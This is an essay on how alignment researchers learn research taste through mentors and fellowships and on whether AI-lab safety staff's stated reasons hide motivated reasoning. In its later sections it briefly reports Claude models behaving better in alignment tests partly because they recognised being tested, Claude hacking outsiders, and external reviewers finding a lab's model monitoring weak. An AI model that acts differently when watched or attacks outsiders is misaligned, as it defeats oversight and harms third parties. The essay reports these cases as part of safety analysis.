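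On this account, much of taste isn't tacit, because students can learn most of the conceptual framework and the strategic picture from papers and conversations. Nanda finds intuition harder to teach. He compares it to a neural network that starts out making bad guesses and needs many examples to improve. Researchers can find out within minutes whether a graph was worth plotting, and an experiment may take hours or days, but feedback on the choice of a project comes much more slowly.

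A mentor can supply many more examples. Nanda advises researchers to predict what their mentor will say before asking a question, and to find out why whenever they get it wrong. He then suggests repeating the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asking what they have missed, which he calls one of his most effective ways of learning from people. When reading papers, he suggests guessing the methods and results before looking. He also recommends keeping a research log and reviewing each decision once its results arrive.

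Suppose Ines, who dropped her lie detector after its 89% score made her suspicious, takes on a student, Tomas. His detector scores 94%, and he asks whether to start writing the paper. He predicts she will say yes, but she tells him to test it on questions the model can't answer. When he asks why, she tells him about the classifier that turned out to be counting exclamation marks. Tomas learns to check what a high score is measuring, which Ines might never have thought to tell him if he hadn't asked.

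If Tomas asks Ines five such questions a week, he will have 60 answers after 12 weeks. He might finish one project in that time. But he is learning to predict Ines, who is sometimes wrong. If she makes the right choice 70 times out of 100 and he can predict her choices 90% of the time, he will probably copy about 27 of her 30 mistakes. Nanda's advice to study a mentor's reasons should help, because Tomas may notice a bad reason even when he can't yet judge the conclusion.

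### Two fellowships

Alignment has few doctoral programmes of its own, so many newcomers find a mentor through a fellowship. One such fellowship, MATS, has 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Its next cohort will spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London from January 2027. Fellows will get housing, meals and $6,400 a month, and technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. More than 80% of those who apply for an extension get another 6 to 12 months.

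Applicants to MATS first submit a general application. Those who want to do experimental research then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. Applicants who advance apply to particular mentors, who rank the people they want, often after an interview or a trial task. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and around 120 received offers.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Mentors at Anthropic pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. The listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts offered $3,850 a week, according to Anthropic.

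Fellows who choose from a mentor's list get plenty of practice at designing experiments and interpreting results, but less at finding problems nobody has suggested. They do learn which ideas an experienced researcher considers worth pitching, and four months is hardly long enough to learn much from choosing a bad problem anyway. But such a fellowship mostly trains the parts of taste where feedback is already quick.

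There is little evidence on how much taste fellows acquire. Participants in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort rated their own improvement in research taste at 1.35 points out of 10, a little below their gain in technical depth (1.53). These ratings may be too high, because people who have just spent months on a programme are likely to think they have improved.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 training programmes, including these two, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. She suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be about equally good. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, not only to help those who wouldn't otherwise have been hired. He said many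 of its alumni were in that second group, though. A programme could use her design to measure whether it improves research taste by giving both groups the same taste test a few months later.

### What a taste test predicts

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 short reports dated 10 May, analyses a taste test that MATS used for its summer 2026 cohort. It names no author, and MATS doesn't seem to have acknowledged it publicly. It probably came from someone working with MATS, because it relies on application records and mentor evaluations that outsiders wouldn't have, and recommends changes to the next selection round. Its tables look more reliable than its commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. For example, it claims that references from government or policy organisations count against applicants, but its table shows that applicants with such references did slightly better than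 others.

The taste test asked applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction. The analysis compares their scores with whether at least one MATS mentor ranked them, and reports the result as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. For the 393 applicants who took the test, the AUC was 0.634, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Mentors ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them.

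MATS also had a language model grade applicants' research skills, technical ability and soft skills from their applications, and combined the grades into a composite score. For these 393 people, the composite's AUC was 0.624, almost the same as the taste test's, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.03). In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, combining them raised the AUC to 0.669, though the improvement could be due to chance.

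The low correlation would make sense if the test measured a kind of judgment that an impressive CV doesn't show. But mentors could choose whether to use the test, and those who did apparently saw the results, so the scores may predict rankings partly because mentors took them into account. The sample also included 24 people who had been caught misusing AI. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 average for honest applicants in the top group, but mentors ranked only three of them. The test would probably have predicted rankings better without them, but their scores also suggest that an AI can do well on it.

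Mentors' rankings are only predictions about who will do good research. When the analysis appeared, the summer fellows hadn't yet produced any results to compare with their test scores. In three earlier cohorts, a coding test had predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The taste test could turn out the same way. The low correlation is weaker evidence against the coding test than it seems, because mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom had presumably scored well.

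Other application data didn't predict mentors' ratings very well either, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people (*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*). Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more out of ten, and one of the two who did best had started out as "below average".

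### A score for agreeing about risks

The summer 2026 application also produced a "theory-of-change alignment score", which *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines. Applicants ranked a list of AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. The name is a little misleading, because applicants didn't need to explain how any research would reduce those risks.

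The score had an AUC of 0.646 for predicting which of 2,199 applicants mentors would rank. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Among people who reached the final stage of the experimental track, the AUC was 0.612. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in predicted almost nothing (AUC 0.525).

The score may identify people who have thought carefully about AI risk, since someone who has read a lot about it will probably come closer to the reference order. It will also favour people who agree with whoever wrote that order. An applicant with an excellent argument for a different order would lose points and get no credit for the argument. The analysis recommends keeping the question as an effective screen that takes little effort, but a programme that wants independent thinkers should at least read the reasons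 some low scorers gave.

### Who chooses the mentors

Students are likely to inherit some of their mentors' blind spots, so it matters who gets to be a mentor. MATS calls its method a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but the programme expected to take only 80. Twelve advisors rated the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly judging those whose fields they knew. MATS accepted applicants with an average of at least 7, and some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

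Six of the twelve advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, and one worked on agent foundations. Having more advisors in a field didn't simply help its applicants. MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 in interpretability, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control and 6 of 15 in a broad category that includes agent foundations. MATS says it gave extra weight to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. Because only one advisor specialized in agent foundations, that person's taste could matter a great deal.

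One commenter complained that statistics about anonymous advisors didn't let outsiders check the chain. MATS had promised not to name any advisor without permission, because it wanted honest ratings. It later named ten of the twelve advisors, including Nanda and Ethan Perez. Outsiders can now look up what most of the advisors work on, but they still can't see the ratings each advisor gave.

Working with more than one mentor might reduce the problem. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites a 2018 analysis of almost 19,000 researchers, which linked success to combining ideas from doctoral and postdoctoral mentors whose expertise differed slightly. Tomas could also ask two mentors the same question and predict both answers. If safety researchers agree as little as those in *TASTE* did, he would soon learn which of Ines's preferences were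 only hers.

### Who gets a mentor, and for what

Connections also matter. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. Some of this gap must reflect experience, because people usually get such referees by doing safety work. But an equally able applicant from another field may not have one.

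In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. A fellowship gives outsiders a chance to earn such a reference. In a voluntary survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. Of these benefits, only improved skills could be a sign of better taste.

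An applicant with an open-ended question may find it especially hard to get a mentor. One MATS mentor recalled spending a three-month internship in 2017 thinking about AI safety and writing a few blog posts. The mentor thought this had encouraged deeper thinking later on, but saw a conflict for today's fellows between such open-ended thinking and the easily evaluated projects that most help their careers. For a recent cohort, the mentor had therefore picked people who seemed happy to sit and think without feeling pressure to produce anything. A newcomer with no doctorate or programming experience replied that mentors like this were incredibly hard to find, because most wanted to test a specific hypothesis.

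That may change as AI takes over more of the experimental work. Most of the technical organisations in the MATS interviews expected people who can create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. They also thought that three-month projects were often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Anyone who wants to train more original researchers may have to support trainees for longer, which will be difficult while mentors are so scarce.

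### Advice that leaves the choice open

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* includes TsviBT's notes to mentors on teaching students to think about hard problems without telling them what to think. TsviBT suggests giving very motivated students firm but highly abstract advice, and compares this to climbing, where a coach shouldn't tell you where to put your foot but might tell you to try a wider variety of methods. Such advice points the student in a useful direction but leaves them to work out the move.

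TsviBT also warns mentors against telling students to defer to a particular person on a key question. Such advice can be tested with Yudkowsky's imaginary "chronophone", which lets you talk to someone in the distant past but transmits the method behind your advice instead of the words. If you say "trust this expert about alignment", the person in the past hears "trust your own era's experts", which would often have been bad advice. Advice such as "look for the reason your idea can't work" would have been useful in any era.

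Abstract advice passes on fewer of the mentor's mistaken opinions, but it is harder to learn from. If Ines says only "be more suspicious of good results", Tomas has no definite answer to predict and may not realise that the advice applies to his detector. TsviBT has tried to mentor several people this way and says it is unknown whether it worked.

Nanda's method seems better suited to decisions that an experiment will soon test, because Tomas can find out within a week whether Ines was right. Ines has had little feedback on her choice of problems, so he has less reason to copy her there. If the applicant with the question about shifting concepts asked Ines whether it was central, she could say she didn't know and ask what an AI would have to be like for the question not to matter.

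## Do lab researchers' stated reasons reveal or hide their interests?

Newcomers who learn research taste from a mentor at an AI company may also learn to see the company's questions as the important ones, and many of them go on to work there. Supporters of explicit reasoning want these researchers to say why they chose a project, or why they work for a company whose products frighten them. They hope this will let other people spot motivated reasoning, in which someone steers towards a conclusion they have an interest in reaching.

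Safety researchers at AI companies have several interests that could influence them. They usually receive equity as well as a salary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic has filed to go public. Researchers who resign lose access to unreleased models, and many of their friends work for the same company. Few people also want to conclude that they have spent years making the world more dangerous.

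Self-image can bias researchers' reasoning even without a financial motive. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, describes how he played down colleagues' warnings for years. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and says he fell into motivated reasoning so that he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time.

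Confidentiality limits what researchers say, even when they think clearly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, once asked forum readers what the company should do differently. He promised to read every answer but said he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private, so readers couldn't tell which suggestions he agreed with.

### Changed beliefs, selected people and limited speech

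Suppose Lena, who posted her theory of impact on LessWrong, now works for an AI company and says nothing in public against its plans. The job may have changed her mind, she may have been drawn to the company because she already agreed with its plans, or she may disagree and be unable to say so. These explanations differ in whether she agreed with the plans before she joined and whether she agrees now.

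| What the job mainly does | Lena before joining | Lena in private, while employed | Lena in public, while employed | Lena after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her beliefs | Worried | Not worried | Not worried | Perhaps worried again, after a while |
| Selects her for her beliefs | Not worried | Not worried | Not worried | Not worried |
| Limits what she may say | Worried | Worried | Silent | Openly worried |

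Her public statements while employed tell you very little about which row she is in.

Selection can make a company's staff agree with each other without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of 100 safety researchers think work inside AI companies does more good than harm. Twenty of those 50 take company jobs, as do two of the 50 who disagree. Then 20 of the 22 employees (91%) hold this view, compared with 30 of the 78 researchers outside (38%). If an outsider asked the employees, 20 would sincerely endorse the work, but their agreement would mostly reflect who had applied.

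Researchers have to assign an interest at random to find out whether it changes beliefs. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review several such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of people played the two sides of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same evidence, guessed what a judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for a close guess. They then tried to agree on a settlement.

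When people knew their side before they read the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Nobody had chosen a side, so selection can't explain the difference. People seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own favour as they read it, even though they would have earned more by guessing accurately.

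Telling people about the bias didn't help, because they mostly expected it to affect their opponent. But having them list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. This supports the explicit-reasoning norm, at least in versions that ask people to write down what is wrong with their own position. The result also suggests that Lena should form an opinion about a company's safety plan before it offers her a job.

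An hour-long mock lawsuit can't show how ten years of employment affects people. But the participants were influenced even though they had no colleagues, no careers at stake and only a few dollars to gain, so real jobs probably have at least as much influence.

### Declaring an interest

Many professions deal with conflicts of interest by making people declare them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that such declarations can make advice worse. They asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar up close sent each of them a suggestion.

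Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses and nobody mentioned this, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. The people guessing trusted the disclosed advice less, but they didn't lower their guesses enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than those of people who knew nothing about the conflict.

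Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. The second explanation is more worrying for AI safety, because a researcher who begins a post with "I work for Anthropic, so discount this accordingly" may feel less need to look for weak points in the argument. But the advisers were dealing with strangers and had no reputation to protect, which probably made exaggeration easier. In a later experiment by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest did so more often if they would otherwise have had to disclose it, so disclosure may work best on people who haven't yet accepted the money.

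In medicine, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers for the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The usual checks on study quality didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still get a favourable result, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's. AI companies have similar freedom when they choose which safety tests to run.

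Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a far larger gap in their 1998 study of 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it doesn't, compared with 10 of the other 75. The articles' quality didn't explain the difference, so a reader who chose a review only for its quality could easily have picked a misleading one. The figures don't show whether tobacco companies changed their authors' minds or found authors who already had doubts.

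### Why a good argument may prove little

Suppose Lena writes a good essay explaining why safety research at her company reduces the risk from AI, and you want to know whether she reasoned soundly or started from the conclusion she wanted. If a sound reasoner in her position would write an essay this good with probability 0.9, and someone rationalizing would with probability 0.8, the essay is evidence for sound reasoning by a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or only about 1.1 to 1. If you began with even odds, the probability that she reasoned soundly rises from 50% to about 53%.

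The probability of 0.8 is an assumption, but clever people who know a subject well can defend almost any position in it. Two things make the figure more plausible: Kulveit's point that people often reach a conclusion by one process and justify it by another, and the finding that having to defend a view can make people who already hold it more one-sided. In mathematics the second figure would be much lower, because a rationalizer can't easily produce a valid proof of something false.

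A bad essay would be stronger evidence than a good one. On the same figures, a sound reasoner fails to produce a good essay with probability 0.1 and a rationalizer with probability 0.2, so a failure lowers the probability that the writer is a sound reasoner from 50% to 33%. Asking for reasons can identify some weak reasoners, but it can't show that the rest are sound. Unfortunately, it also flags people who have good judgment but can't explain it.

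Lena's motives don't matter if readers can check every step. A paper with public code and data can be judged on its contents, whoever paid for it. Her motives matter when readers have to trust her choice of evidence, her overall weighing of it, or results that the company keeps secret. Arguments about whether a company should exist require a lot of trust in all three.

### Evidence that would tell you more

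Lena could say in advance what would make her leave. Suppose that before joining, she writes that she will resign if the company releases a model against its safety testers' advice, and the company later does so. If a sound reasoner would then resign with probability 0.7 and a rationalizer with probability 0.2, resigning is evidence for sound reasoning by 3.5 to 1, and staying is evidence for rationalizing by about 2.7 to 1. Either way, her friends learn much more than they did from the essay.

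People can make such conditions so vague that nothing would violate them, and circumstances can change in ways that make staying reasonable. Company promises have the same problem. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for more capable models, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. That may be right, but a commitment is weak evidence if the people who made it can rewrite it when it starts to constrain them. Because the original policy was public, critics could at least see what had changed and ask why.

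Another test is whether someone checks welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students tested their saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency, using a paper strip that was supposed to change colour but never did. About half the students retested themselves when an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, compared with fewer than one in five when it meant they were healthy.

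Unequal checking can distort a body of research even when every result is honest. Suppose a team gets ten welcome results and ten unwelcome ones, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. It repeats eight of the unwelcome experiments and two of the welcome ones, and repeating an experiment always exposes any mistake. On average, 1.6 false welcome results survive but only 0.4 false unwelcome ones. A reader would find nothing wrong with any of the team's papers, but could see the unequal checking in its lab notes.

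Anthropic's record on this is mixed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, Jack Lindsey's team traced much of the improvement to the model recognising the tests. But after incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, the company wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This was the explanation that suited Anthropic best, and the company later had to withdraw it. Calvin's list of complaints also includes this episode.

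Comparing researchers' views before and after they leave a lab could show whether the job had limited what they said. But journalists mostly hear from people who leave in protest, a small and unusual share of those who leave. A fairer comparison would include people who left to have children or move to another city. Researchers could also give someone outside the company a dated, sealed statement of their views each year, to be opened after they leave. If these statements matched what they said after leaving but not what they had said in public while employed, the company had limited their speech. If the statements changed in the first year or two, the job had probably changed their beliefs. Nobody seems to have tried this.

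### Three departures

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on a safety team. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon said their safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to go faster, but didn't accuse them of faking it. Coxon also said that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to overtake them if they stopped.

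According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of Coxon's equity in the company would have vested. People rarely give up that much money for a view they don't hold, so the resignation is much better evidence of sincerity than an essay would have been. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, but the accusation covered OpenAI too. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

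Sincere people can be wrong, so Coxon's resignation adds little support for their forecast. In the same interview, Coxon said they hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what competitive pressure would do later. That admission weakened Coxon's own case, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the argument that fixing problems as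 they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

Robinson's job had been to explain the company's safety work to the public. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes it as leading transparency work on the safety team. A launch report covers the tests a company ran on one model, and nobody would expect it to discuss whether the staff were rushing too much. The 12 reports could therefore be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what Robinson, their lead writer, came to see as the main problem. Robinson may have reached that view only towards the end, so the omission doesn't show that the company was suppressing it. But readers who wanted to know whether OpenAI was careful enough couldn't have learned Robinson's answer from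 the most explicit documents it published.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst, which he attributes partly to luck. He had meant to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's resignation made him want to do it sooner. He may just have been busy, but the delay is consistent with the idea that people hold views for some time before they state them publicly.

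### The case for staying

Hubinger answered Coxon the next day, while still working for Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc points out that Hubinger said this openly and without prompting.

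An employee whose reasoning simply followed the company's interests would be less likely to write that, though it is hard to say how much less. Some people suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and Coxon thought it necessary to insist that this was not a marketing stunt. A warning about future superintelligence also harms a company less than a warning about the model it is selling now.

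Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, says Hubinger means the figure and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone could make money from language models. If so, Anthropic's money can't have created his worry about AI. But a company can employ safety staff who worry about AI, as long as they believe that working there is the best response to the danger. Hubinger's early worries don't show whether he would believe this if he worked somewhere else, and they don't show that he is wrong to believe it.

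Lab researchers also have a strong argument for staying, because their jobs give them access that outsiders lack. Lindsey's team could suppress Claude's awareness of being tested only because it had access to the model's internals. Even Bengio, who urges safety staff to leave, grants that they have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". A safety researcher who resigns loses access to the logs of unreleased models, and their replacement may care less about safety.

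Amodei argues that being at the frontier gives Anthropic more influence. In a public reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. He says he has learned repeatedly that this is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He also lists safety measures that cost the company money over the past year, including support for a California AI law when regulation was unpopular, strict safeguards against biological misuse, and a delay to its Mythos model.

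Calvin's examples on the other side include deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that those were ordinary business and that some of the other complaints were about things Anthropic could have handled better. He also noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his own examples. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety measures came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did.

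According to the argument from influence, Anthropic should build the best models it can. A company interested only in profit would do the same, so building them is no evidence that Anthropic believes the argument. Its expensive precautions are better evidence, because a company interested only in profit would have taken fewer of them. Outsiders can also test the argument. If Anthropic is raising the standard for everyone, its rivals should copy these precautions sooner than they would have adopted them without Anthropic. Amodei could strengthen his case by saying how little copying would convince him that the strategy had failed.

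### What an outside reviewer could see

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI systems, has compared some of Anthropic's published reasons with material the public can't read. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

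In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and to a much lesser extent because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

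METR's reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On this point, at least, Anthropic's published reasons made it look better than its private ones did. Anthropic may have had good grounds for withholding the examples, since a description of how a monitor failed could help someone get past it. But METR couldn't publish them either, so readers have to trust the reviewers' judgment.

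Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, none of them to their conclusions. Readers never see a vetoed review, so a run of mild reviews would prove little. A harsh review is better evidence, because a company that used its veto to hide criticism would probably have blocked it. Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly lightweight, though, and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written about itself.

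METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared its internal report and extensive private data. It could still redact private information, but METR could reveal that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it, so readers know roughly how much they aren't seeing. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

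Because Anthropic had written out its argument, METR's reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A bare assurance that the models were safe would have given them much less to examine. But the public argument omitted the evidence that showed them the monitoring was weak, so they could not have learned this by reading the argument closely.

### Critics have interests too

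METR's staff need access to AI companies to do their work, and many know the people they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR has too few people to check a company like Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Benton, who will now work for METR, admires the manager of the team he left. None of this makes METR's findings wrong, and its reviews don't read as lenient, but METR is only partly independent of the companies it assesses.

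Bengio has an interest in the advice he gives. He runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wants people who leave the companies to work on such projects. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero when he wrote the essay. He might have written much the same thing whether he had reasoned soundly or simply wanted to hire good researchers. His admission that there are real reasons to stay counts in his favour, as does his account of how he once fooled himself. To apply the stricter test, he would have to say what would convince him that safety staff do more good inside the companies.

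Independent researchers and critics don't have shares to protect, but they may depend just as much on holding a particular opinion. A writer who has spent ten years warning that AI will kill everyone would lose readers, and perhaps friends, by deciding that a company had solved the problem. A theorist on a one-year grant has a reason to keep concluding that theory is neglected. The experiment with the motorcyclist's lawsuit suggests that a few dollars and an hour in a role are enough to bias people, and the writer and the theorist have far more at stake.

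Ngo wrote in 2026 that rationalists and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, tend to avoid thinking about how incentives and power skew their judgment. He found this striking because they think so clearly about other things. He gave himself as an example, saying he had accepted a job at a new alignment organisation without considering carefully enough how joining it might do harm, although he often discusses the problem in the abstract. He wrote this after the organisation had withdrawn its offer, which gave him a reason to think less of it, so his later view of the organisation may also be biased.

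He also recalled people at OpenAI urging one another to be careful so as to preserve their political capital. He thought they were mostly afraid of making the chief executive angry, though they might describe their motives differently. Even so, "preserving political capital" is an explicit reason, and colleagues could have debated it at length without mentioning fear.

The applicant with the question about shifting concepts has spent two years reading about it and could receive $60,000 to study it. Those are reasons to discount the applicant's feeling that the question is central, just as a reviewer would discount an Anthropic employee's feeling that Anthropic is doing good. But if the applicant has promised to drop the project if one of four named approaches turns out not to assume fixed concepts, the fund can keep that promise on file. If someone later shows that one of them doesn't, and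 the applicant still asks for a renewal, the reviewers will have evidence about the applicant's motives that they couldn't have gotten from a better essay.
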